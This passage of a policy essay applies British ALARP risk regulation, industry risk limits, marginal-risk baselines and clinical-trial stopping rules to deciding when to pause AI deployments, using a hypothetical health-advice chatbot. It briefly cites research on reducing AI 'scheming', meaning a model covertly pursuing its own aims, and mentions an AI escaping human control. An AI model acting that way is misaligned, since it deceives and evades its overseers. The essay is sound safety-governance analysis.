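There is also some doubt about whether 50 deaths at once should count for more than 50 separate deaths. HSE tells its inspectors that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. However, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's since-withdrawn guidance on major chemical hazards, reported that researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and it favoured counting expected deaths instead. On that approach, a faulty update that gives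 500 people the wrong dose in one day is no worse than 500 scattered errors of the same kind.

### A worked test of gross disproportion

Suppose that the health-advice chatbot sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. A fix would cost £5 million and prevent one expected death over the rest of the chatbot's time in use. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1.69 million of this represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output. The ratio of cost to benefit is therefore

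£5,000,000 ÷ £2,264,000 ≈ 2.2.

HSE explained in 2001 that its value of £1 million meant an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so the value is not the price of a particular person's life.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says a company may reject a measure as not worth doing if the ratio of its cost to its benefit exceeds a number called the disproportion factor. Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed this factor, but HSE lists rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors take from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry.

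| People at risk | Disproportion factor | Most that a company must spend to prevent one expected death | The £5 million fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | 2 | £4.5 million | Optional |
| Workers | Up to 3 | £6.8 million | Required at a factor of 3 |
| Public, high risk | 10 | £22.6 million | Required |

The fix and the number of deaths it prevents are the same in every row. The factor rises because people who already face a high risk have a stronger claim to protection, which is how HSE interprets Tucker's remark about cost. HSE's second reason is that a higher factor leaves more room for error where mistakes in the estimates would lead to more deaths.

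Nobody has worked out exactly how the factor should rise. The COMAH guidance set the minimum at 1, because anything lower would be a bias against safety, and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10, but said that how the factor should rise between them was "still unclear". If a fix costs 5 times its benefit, a company that argues for a factor of 3 can leave it out, while an inspector who argues for 8 will insist on it.

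A small change in the estimated benefit would also reverse the "optional" result in the first row. If the fix prevented 1.2 expected deaths instead of one, the ratio would fall to about 1.8, and the fix would be compulsory even at a disproportion factor of 2. HSE warns that estimates for rare major accidents can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. With that much uncertainty, a ratio only slightly above the disproportion factor is weak evidence that a company may leave the safeguard out.

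### Applying the limits to a running system

Comparing the chatbot's threshold for serious injuries with the regulator's limits on the risk of death requires an assumption about how many of those injuries are fatal. If one in 50 is fatal, then at five serious injuries per million sessions, someone who uses the chatbot 100 times a year has a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, which is in the tolerable band.

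But HSE also assesses risk for hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard. A patient who consults the chatbot about three times a day, or 1,000 times a year, would be at the public limit of 1 in 10,000, and one who consults it 2,000 times a year would be at twice the limit. If every session is equally dangerous, the company could solve the problem by capping sessions per user instead of pausing the whole service. However, the limit is meant for people who have a risk imposed on them, and most chatbot users choose to use the service.

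The upper limit is a tolerable-harm threshold, so a company can base a stopping rule on it and pause or restrict the system when the evidence shows that someone's risk is above the limit. At chemical sites, the COMAH guidance required operators to reduce such a risk "almost irrespective of cost". HSE allows activities to exceed the limit briefly in some cases, such as when emergency services are saving lives.

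ALARP is a rule for reducing risk in a plant that is assumed to be running. Under the COMAH guidance, operators with risks in the tolerable band were to ask "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and then "Why have I not done it?" Their answers would be a list of improvements and a reason for each one they had not made.

HSE largely rules out using ALARP to require that a system be switched off, even though switching it off would also reduce its risk. If a business cannot achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE says it could not reject the design to prevent the business from going ahead. It could only ask how to make the design's risk ALARP. HSE expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses have several ways to achieve their purpose.

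ALARP alone therefore never requires a company to end a deployment, but a company that ignores it may still face a halt. For instance, HSE can use its enforcement powers to prevent further work on a design whose risks are not ALARP. The halt enforces the duty to make improvements, so work can in effect restart once the company has made them.

### Pauses to install a fix

ALARP can require a short pause when a company has to take a system offline to repair it. HSE counts the cost of a temporary shutdown as part of the sacrifice. If the £5 million fix also meant a week offline at a cost of £1 million, the ratio would rise from 2.2 to about 2.7, and the fix would still be compulsory under a factor of 3. If the week cost £2 million, the ratio would be 3.1 and the company could refuse. But HSE expects companies to reduce shutdown costs by doing such work during planned maintenance, so the fix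 might become compulsory again at the next scheduled update.

The harm that a pause does to users is harder to fit into this rule. HSE says that a company should not adopt a safety measure if it creates a new danger that, even after proper controls, is greater than the one it removes. But HSE says that a railway raising its fares need not consider whether some passengers will switch to travelling by car, which is more dangerous, because the railway cannot control their choices. HSE leaves that question to the government.

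A paused chatbot resembles the railway because its users go elsewhere for advice. Under the railway principle, a company considering the one-week pause described earlier could count the ten serious injuries the pause would prevent and leave out the sixteen it would cause. A regulator that applied this principle to AI would overstate the case for pausing useful systems, unless someone else compared the injuries prevented with those caused.

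### Small pilots and old models

HSE requires companies to follow established good practice even when an activity is brief and involves few people. If good practice calls for a guard over a machine's moving parts, the guard must be there however briefly anyone uses the machine. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could not leave out a standard check on medicine doses just because only 500 people were trying the service.

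HSE accepts that an old plant may remain riskier than a new one even after its owner has done everything reasonably practicable, because safeguards cost more to add later and the old plant may have few years of operation left. Similarly, a developer might be right not to retrain a model that it will retire in two months. The argument is weaker for a software filter that costs no more to add to the old model than to the new one, and it doesn't justify repeating a known fault in the next model.

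*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It criticises AI developers and researchers for concentrating on the moment of release. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers maintain a safety case from design until they retire the system. According to the paper, an AI safety case usually amounts to showing that tests before release found nothing dangerous.

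Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that reported reducing the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the remainder may be residual risk that the developer accepts. Under ALARP, the developer would have to explain why it could not reasonably reduce the risk further, and do so again whenever a better technique appeared.

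### When the company estimates its own costs

A company that doesn't want to install a safeguard has an incentive to exaggerate its cost, so HSE tells its inspectors to challenge costs that look excessive. The company can't use the price of a deluxe version when a standard one would do, and it must subtract any savings from the safeguard. If a shutdown only delays income, the company may count little more than the lost interest on that income. HSE also ignores the company's ability to pay. For chemical hazards, HSE had databases of safety measures and their costs compiled for its assessors.

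The strongest protection is that a company cannot use a cost calculation to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. This protection is largely missing for advanced AI because, as Feakins and colleagues note, other industries derive their safety requirements from well-established regulations and standards, which frontier AI still lacks. A developer could therefore make its own estimate of what retraining a model would cost, and an inspector would have little to compare it with.

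The company's estimate of the risk can matter more than its estimate of the cost. HSE gives the example of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 at the example's 2003 values, because the explosion will almost certainly never happen. If the company must spend up to 10 times the benefit, it might have to spend about £93,000. If the true probability were ten times higher, it might have to spend about £930,000. Unless someone independent checks both estimates, a developer could pass the test by choosing favourable figures.

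### When the benefits go to someone else

ALARP does correct one imbalance between those who profit and those who suffer, because it requires employers to count the whole loss from a death and not only their own share. HSE estimates that a workplace death costs society £2,264,000, of which employers bear only £111,200. The person who dies and others directly affected bear about £2 million, and the government bears the rest. An employer who considered only its own losses would calculate a ratio of 45 for the £5 million fix and refuse to pay for it.

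The ALARP rule does not consider who benefits from the activity. HSE used the example of a dam, which endangers people nearby while people further away share the benefits. An AI model might similarly speed up the work of software engineers while making it easier for criminals to attack hospital computers. The upper limit gives each patient some protection, since no gain to the engineers would normally justify exposing a patient to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. A patient whose risk is 1 in 20,000 could still object that she gets nothing in return. The ALARP calculation does not address her objection, because it would be the same whether or not she benefited. In 1988 the regulator left such disputes to public discussion, representative institutions and the courts.

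### When the worst case is a catastrophe

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone to kill a million people. That is ten expected deaths a year, and preventing them is worth £22.6 million at the current official value. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £226 million a year to remove the risk. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the limit would be about £2.3 million. Nobody knows how to measure this probability, and depending on its value, the duty could range from funding a small team to funding a major research programme.

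Feakins and colleagues write that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite". They argue that the rule "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) eases this difficulty, because whoever is responsible for the risk might still choose to deploy if the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

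This doesn't work if the severity is infinite. Any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss has infinite value, so no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to keep adopting every safeguard that helped at all. ALARP gives a usable answer only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe or makes the comparison by judgement instead of arithmetic. HSE often allows judgement, but that judgement still depends on a view of how bad extinction would be, and the view is less visible than a stated value.

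The British scheme also applies the upper limit before ALARP. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. It also says that society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. If extinction is one of those risks, a developer cannot justify deployment on the grounds that further safeguards are too expensive.

A numerical limit on very large accidents would be very strict. The COMAH guidance assumed that the tolerable frequency of an accident falls in proportion to the number of people it kills. On that assumption, the criterion for 50 deaths implies a limit of 1 in 100 million a year for an accident that kills a million. The regulator never intended the criterion for accidents that large, but the calculation suggests that a few years of safe use could do little to prove that an AI system meets such a limit.

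Defenders of ALARP can reply that banning every activity that could conceivably lead to catastrophe would rule out almost everything. HSE normally asks companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable dangers, although it makes exceptions for events such as a severe earthquake at a major hazard site. So before anyone can apply ALARP to AI, someone has to decide whether an AI catastrophe is credible enough to count. People who share MIRI's expectations would place advanced AI in the unacceptable band, where the cost of safeguards is irrelevant, while people who consider the danger remote would place it in the tolerable band and ask which safeguards are worth the cost.

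## Acceptable-risk levels in other industries and what to compare AI harm with

HSE's bands specify how much yearly risk of death one person may face. Regulators of aircraft, chemicals and rockets have their own figures, which range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion. An AI developer that needs a tolerable-harm threshold could borrow one of these figures, or it could compare its system with whatever people used before or with rival AI systems. The same chatbot can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the choice of test may determine whether a deployment stops.

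### Limits for aircraft, nuclear power, chemicals and cars

The aircraft limit below comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) advice to manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports the nuclear and chemical limits. The American research organisation RAND proposed the standard for cars in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016).

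| Activity | Level | Unit | Who set or proposed it | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion | Per flight hour, for each kind of failure that could kill several people | FAA, which began assigning probabilities in 1982 | Adding safety-critical systems should not make catastrophic accidents more likely |
| Nuclear power (UK) | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Risks people already accept in activities such as driving |
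| Transport of dangerous substances (UK) | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, acceptable below 1 in a million | Yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people | Health and Safety Commission | A separate limit on accidents with many victims |
| Hazardous sites and tunnels (Switzerland) | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion, acceptable below 1 in 100 billion | The same | Federal Office for the Environment | The same |
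| Automated cars | Safer than the average human driver | Harm compared with human driving | RAND (proposal) | Waiting for perfect cars costs lives |

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the aircraft figure to a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident per billion hours.

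Few of the other figures were derived so clearly. Koessler and colleagues found three main methods: looking at the risks people accept in daily life, weighing costs against benefits, and copying other industries, which most regulators seem to have done. Many use the same limit on one person's risk of death, 1 in a million per year, but their limits for large accidents differ widely. The Swiss limits are 100,000 times as strict as the British ones for the same number of deaths, although one set covers fixed sites and the other covers transport.

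### Why an AI developer cannot copy the numbers

The limit of 1 in a billion is per flight hour and per kind of failure, so it can't be compared directly with the yearly risk of 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. If nobody survives system failures, a passenger who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft that just meet the overall target has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in one, which is ten times HSE's level.

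If one serious injury in 50 is fatal, as assumed earlier, the patient who uses the health-advice chatbot 100 times a year also has a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death. If each session lasts six minutes, he spends ten hours a year with the chatbot, so it is ten times as dangerous per hour as the passenger's aircraft. An hourly limit could therefore stop the chatbot and allow the aircraft, while a yearly limit would allow both or stop both.

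How strict a limit is also depends on which dangers it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. If a developer took a limit meant for every injury its chatbot might cause and applied it to wrong doses alone, it would be far more lenient than it appeared.

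Koessler and colleagues raise the same issue about time and place. The US nuclear safety goals cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. An AI system can do harm anywhere, and a terrorist it helps may need several years to build a weapon, so a limit on harm within 12 months would not count the attack.

People also judge risks differently when they have chosen them, which is why HSE is stricter about risks to the public than about risks to workers. US oil and gas facilities must also meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. One AI model can affect both people who chose the risk and people who did not. A patient may choose to consult it at home, a hospital may use it on another patient without asking her, and a criminal may use it against someone who has never heard of it. A single risk limit borrowed from another industry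 cannot suit all three people.

Aviation regulators had decades of accident statistics to draw on when they chose their target. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), high-risk AI has no accident record from which to derive an acceptable failure rate, and no major jurisdiction has publicly set one. The paper points out that AI is entering work such as emergency response and clinical triage, where people used to rely on instinct and nobody has agreed on such a rate.

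Aircraft engineers can calculate a system's failure rate from its parts, but the FAA doesn't rely on that calculation alone. It requires manufacturers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. It counts several failures as one unless they are shown to be independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that this kind of safeguard is very hard to reproduce for AI, because AI isn't made of components that engineers can evaluate independently. A fault in a model's weights affects all its users, so it would be a single failure under the aviation definition. A regulator applying that standard would rarely accept the fault just because its calculated probability was low.

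MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* adds that in mature industries the worst possible accident is far less severe than human extinction, and the system being assessed cannot undermine the assessment. An aircraft, for example, doesn't perform better because an inspector is on board. Both points count against using an industrial limit for the most capable AI systems, but they apply less to a chatbot that gets medication doses wrong.

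### How the number of users changes the verdict

If an AI service had 1.2 billion users and each had a 1 in a million chance of dying because of it each year, HSE would class the risk to each individual as broadly acceptable, but there would be 1,200 deaths a year. To reduce that to 12, the developer would have to cut each user's yearly risk to 1 in 100 million.

The developer could object that the total is high only because so many people use the service. If 1,200 smaller companies each served a million people at the same risk, they would also cause 1,200 deaths a year in total, and a regulator probably wouldn't close them all. A bigger service also brings more benefits.

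This is a fair objection to a fixed cap on deaths that ignores benefits, but it doesn't account for how much harm a single company can prevent. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 per death, one fix that prevented all 1,200 deaths would be worth about £2.7 billion a year, while the same fix at one of the small companies would be worth only £2.3 million. The ALARP rule still applies at this low level of risk, so it would require much more of the large company.

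A threshold for societal risk could also limit how many users a company can serve. If the threshold is 100 expected deaths a year and each user's annual risk of death is 1 in a million, the company reaches it at 100 million users. It would then have to make the system safer before adding more users, even though no individual's risk had changed.

### Three standards of comparison

An absolute limit is a fixed level of harm that a system may not exceed, whatever the alternatives. A comparison with existing practice measures a system's harm against the harm people suffer without it, such as the harm caused by human drivers. Marginal risk, in the sense that concerns AI developers most, is the harm a new system adds beyond what existing AI systems already cause.

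Suppose the health-advice chatbot causes five serious injuries per million sessions. The telephone line it replaced caused eight per million calls, and the most harmful rival chatbot causes seven per million sessions.

| Standard | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit of four | Five against four | Pause or restrict |
| Existing practice | Five against eight | Continue |
| Marginal risk over the worst rival | Five against seven | Continue, and perhaps relax the safeguards |

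The absolute limit is the hardest to weaken, because neither a rival's bad record nor a claim about benefits changes it. But it would stop a service that exceeded it even if that service injured fewer people than the one it replaced. Koessler and colleagues suggest a more lenient limit for more beneficial systems, which could avoid this mistake but requires measuring the benefits. Maritime regulators used companies' revenue as a stand-in for benefit and borrowed an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation. For AI, revenue would miss benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

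Existing practice is a clear baseline only when it is clear what people would have done without the AI. One patient would have called a nurse if there were no chatbot, while another would have had no advice. The chatbot may be more dangerous than the nurse but safer than no advice, so averaging the two comparisons could hide harm to the first patient.

### The case for cars only slightly safer than human drivers

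Human drivers are an unusually good baseline because so many people record their accidents. In 2016, when crashes were killing about 30,000 Americans a year, RAND argued that America should allow automated cars once they are safer than the average human driver. *The Enemy of Good* (Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, RAND, 2017) tested this idea with a model of road deaths over several decades.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the model's scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. In the other, regulation delays the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they account for 80% of miles driven within 30 years.

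| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more lives in this comparison, even though people adopt the cars faster when release is late, because the cars start saving lives 20 years sooner and improve by driving more miles. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them and over the short term in most. According to *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a news report on the study, the gain over waiting could be thousands of lives in 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands in 30.

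The result assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers and keep improving. It therefore supports a weaker claim than the economic argument for releasing a system that does net harm at first. Agreement across 500 scenarios is also little evidence about futures in which software updates make the cars worse. Kalra's husband ran a self-driving vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

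A critic can accept that automated cars reduce total deaths and still object that they change who dies and who is to blame. Suppose that automated cars take over a tenth of driving in a country with 37,000 road deaths a year. Human drivers would have caused about 3,700 deaths on those miles, and cars that are 10% safer cause 3,330. That is 370 fewer deaths, but some of the 3,330 people killed would have lived if humans had been driving. They may include a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen. Her family can blame one manufacturer for a design it chose, whereas thousands of separate drivers would have been at fault for the 3,700 deaths.

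Careful drivers could also object, because the average risk includes drunk and distracted drivers. Someone with half the average risk would face 80% more danger in a self-driving car that is only 10% safer than average. Even if she refused to buy one, she would still have to share the road with these cars.

The 370 avoidable deaths still matter, but this is a reason to check separately that pedestrians and other groups are no worse off, instead of relying on the total. Public anger may also affect the total. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She concluded that the right time to release the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

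Human drivers are a poor baseline for deciding when to pause a mature fleet of self-driving cars. If the cars are 90% safer than people, a faulty update could make them nine times as dangerous and they would still be safer than the average driver. A company that paused only when its cars became worse than people would therefore keep them on the road. Comparing each update with the previous version would reveal the fault once the cars had driven enough miles.

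### Marginal risk over other AI systems

Marginal risk is worth measuring because if a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine or a free model, withdrawing one more source protects hardly anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging models with published weights by their marginal risk. It would reserve the most intensive testing and monitoring for releases that surpass the best closed models, and allow lighter measures for those well below them. It acknowledges that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

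Koessler and colleagues favour measuring marginal risk, the increase due to AI, for dangers that exist without it, such as cyberattacks, but would state that increase in absolute terms. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so the same percentage increase would cause many more deaths. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

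The dispute is mainly about using competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies in force in October 2025 and found that at least six companies referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also press the US government to regulate. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

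A company that uses such a clause has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Companies find this difficult even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

Even a company with perfect information could increase the total harm. In the chatbot example, suppose the company has two million sessions a week and relaxes its safeguards until it causes 6.9 injuries per million sessions instead of five. Its rate is still below the rival's rate of seven, as OpenAI's condition requires, but its weekly injuries rise from about 10 to about 14. The number of such accidents grows with the number of people exposed, and the two companies have different users, so the company's extra injuries add to the total.

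For deliberate misuse, the argument works only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from combining it with another. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely. Two models with different strengths may together help an attacker more than either would alone.

### How the baseline ratchets upward

Suppose a rule lets each new chatbot cause up to 0.5 more injuries per million sessions than the most harmful one already available. If the most harmful chatbot now causes five, the tenth new release could cause ten without any company breaking the rule. Five companies that each release two models a year would reach that level in one year. *Marginal Risk is BS*, a forum post, gives a similar example in which ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, so the total risk rises by about 10%.

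Williams and colleagues call this slow accumulation a "boiling frog" effect and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one careless company sets a new baseline and the others quickly lower their safeguards to match. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival would limit the race, but it wouldn't stop the total from growing as more companies moved closer to the worst one.

European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, a principle known by its French acronym GAMAB. Each improvement therefore raises the standard for the next system. Comparing a system with its most dangerous rival has the opposite effect, because each failure lowers the standard.

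One way to reveal risk that builds up over successive models is to measure it against a baseline from a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest current models. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use and recommends that they state which one they use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes developers as choosing between a fixed historical standard and the risk added by a new model.

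The two baselines suit different decisions. A company considering a pause needs to know where its users would go. If they would all move to the rival that causes seven injuries per million sessions, pausing a chatbot that causes five would increase the harm. But if every company reasons this way, none of them pauses, and only the fixed baseline shows how much harm they do together. A regulator that can pause all of them should therefore use the fixed baseline.

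The law already deals with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that he would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

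Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first set a risk threshold, which is the probability and severity of harm they consider too high. Developers would then use it to set capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model that dangerous, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon. Developers can test a model's abilities far more reliably than anyone can estimate the resulting deaths, so capability thresholds would still guide most decisions, including fast responses such as pausing.

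The link between the two is a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. As an invented example, suppose that regulators allow a model to raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by at most 1 in 10,000. Experts estimate that 50 groups a year would seek its help, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without it. A model that doubles each group's chance then adds about

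50 × 1/100,000 = 5 in 10,000,

which is five times the limit. A safeguard that stops nine groups in ten reduces the increase to 0.5 in 10,000. The company would therefore set its capability threshold at the ability to double an attacker's chances, and require this safeguard for any model that reaches it.

The calculation can also justify halting or restricting a model after release, even if nobody has attempted an attack. If someone finds a way around the safeguard, so that it stops only half the groups, the added risk rises to 2.5 in 10,000.

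The weakness of this method is that its estimates could be far off. If 500 groups would seek help instead of 50, the risk is five times the limit even with the safeguard working. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that little accident data exists and that companies would be tempted to produce low estimates. Among other remedies, they suggest having different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds, because the choice involves judgements such as how much to value a human life.

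Developers have mostly adopted the second half of this scheme without the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that capability thresholds usually show that a harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is. This makes it hard to justify a particular safeguard or to say how much it improves safety. Capability thresholds also miss harms that capability tests don't reveal, such as discrimination.

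The baselines also differ. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Some companies also weigh benefits against risks, but that method works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can quantify. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving a margin of safety below any threshold to allow for such uncertainty.

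Companies also disagree about how large that margin should be and how often to test, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Their planned responses range from pausing development to deleting a model's weights.

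## Stopping rules: how many harms justify a pause

After a company chooses what rate of harm it will tolerate, it has to decide how many observed injuries are enough to conclude that the true rate is higher.

### False alarms against missed harms

The health-advice chatbot started with 200,000 sessions a week, so its threshold of five serious injuries per million sessions allows an average of one injury a week. Suppose the company restarts its injury count each week for ten weeks. The table compares a chatbot whose injury rate is exactly at the threshold with one whose rate is twice as high.

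| Injuries in one week that trigger a pause | Chance of pausing the tolerable chatbot within ten weeks | Chance that the dangerous chatbot is still running after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 | 57% | 2% |
| 4 | 17% | 21% |
| 5 | 4% | 58% |

Counting over a longer period reduces both errors. If the company waited ten weeks and paused at 15 or more injuries in total, it would pause the tolerable chatbot 8% of the time and miss the dangerous one 10% of the time. By then, though, the dangerous chatbot would have injured about 20 people.

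As in the two-period example, the right balance depends on how much damage each error does. If leaving a dangerous system running for another month would do nine times as much damage as a needless pause, the company should pause once it believes there is more than a 10% chance that the system is dangerous.

### Why repeated looks inflate false alarms

The company could avoid the ten-week wait by checking the running total every week and pausing as soon as the evidence looked strong. But each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Clinical trials have the same problem. Researchers usually measure evidence with a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, they call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

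*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial of two treatments that each work 30% of the time. After 143 patients in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other had 29, which gives a p-value of 4.2%. Anyone who stopped the trial then would have reported a difference that did not exist. With the full number of patients, the same gap of 16 successes gives a p-value of 21%.

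In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, checking the data twice at the usual 5% significance level raised the false-alarm rate above 8%, and checking four times raised it above 11%. A researcher who kept checking forever would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

### Boundaries in clinical trials

Statisticians correct for repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial near 5%. The table shows, for the three best-known stopping boundaries, the p-value a result must fall below to stop a trial with five evenly spaced looks.

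| Look | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 (final) | 1.6% | 5% | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary uses the same threshold at every look at the data. Haybittle and Peto set a very strict significance level until the final analysis, then apply the usual 5%. O'Brien and Fleming divide the difference between the groups by its standard error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that the trial stops if this figure exceeds a constant divided by the square root of the share of data collected so far. Early results are the least stable, so they have to be extreme to stop the trial.

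The protection requires only a slightly larger sample. In the simulations of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, adding one early look with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519. Researchers can also change when they look by using an "alpha-spending function", which fixes in advance how much of the 5% they may use up by the time they have collected a given share of the data. This is awkward to apply to an AI deployment, which has no planned end and therefore no known total from which to calculate the share.

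### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes sense for a claim of benefit, since an early mistake could put an ineffective drug into general use. If it were applied to harm, stopping at the first look would require near-certainty that the drug was harmful, while patients were still taking it. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says it is usually appropriate to demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. It makes an exception when a benefit seems to be emerging. Researchers may then need a more precise estimate of the harm, because stopping would take the benefit away.

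*Advantages of Bayesian monitoring methods in deciding whether and when to stop*, about a trial of cooling for newborn babies, also favours a lower threshold for harm. It adds that an invasive, hazardous or very expensive treatment might need an especially high probability of benefit.

Researchers sometimes stop a trial for harm without any numerical boundary. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of atabecestat, a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, that planned to enrol 1,650 people. The investigators stopped it after 557 because some patients had serious rises in liver enzymes. They followed the participants for another six months and concluded in the trial's final report that the drug had also worsened cognition. A company that pauses a chatbot and stops monitoring its former users could miss a second harm.

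One case can be enough to justify a pause when its cause is plain. The FDA gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction that doctors can often trace to a drug after seeing a single patient. A heart attack in an elderly patient could have happened without the drug, so investigators have to compare rates between patients who took it and patients who didn't. A transcript in which a chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose is similarly clear. But if a user has a stroke after the chatbot told him to rest, the company would need to know how often similar users have strokes without its advice.

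### A worked sequential test

After every observation, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares how well two possible rates fit the data. It requires no fixed number of looks at the data, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War.

Suppose a larger chatbot service tolerates one serious injury per million sessions and considers three per million intolerable. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed harm. The company assumes that injuries occur independently at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. After c injuries in E million sessions, the data are

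3^c × e^(−2E)

times as likely at the intolerable rate as at the tolerated one. Each injury triples this ratio, and each million sessions without an injury divides it by about 7.4. Under Wald's rule the company pauses the service if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18, and clears it if the ratio falls to 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.105. Taking logarithms turns these limits into two straight lines:

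pause if c ≥ 2.63 + 1.82E,

clear if c ≤ 1.82E − 2.05.

Between the lines, the company keeps the service running and collects more data.

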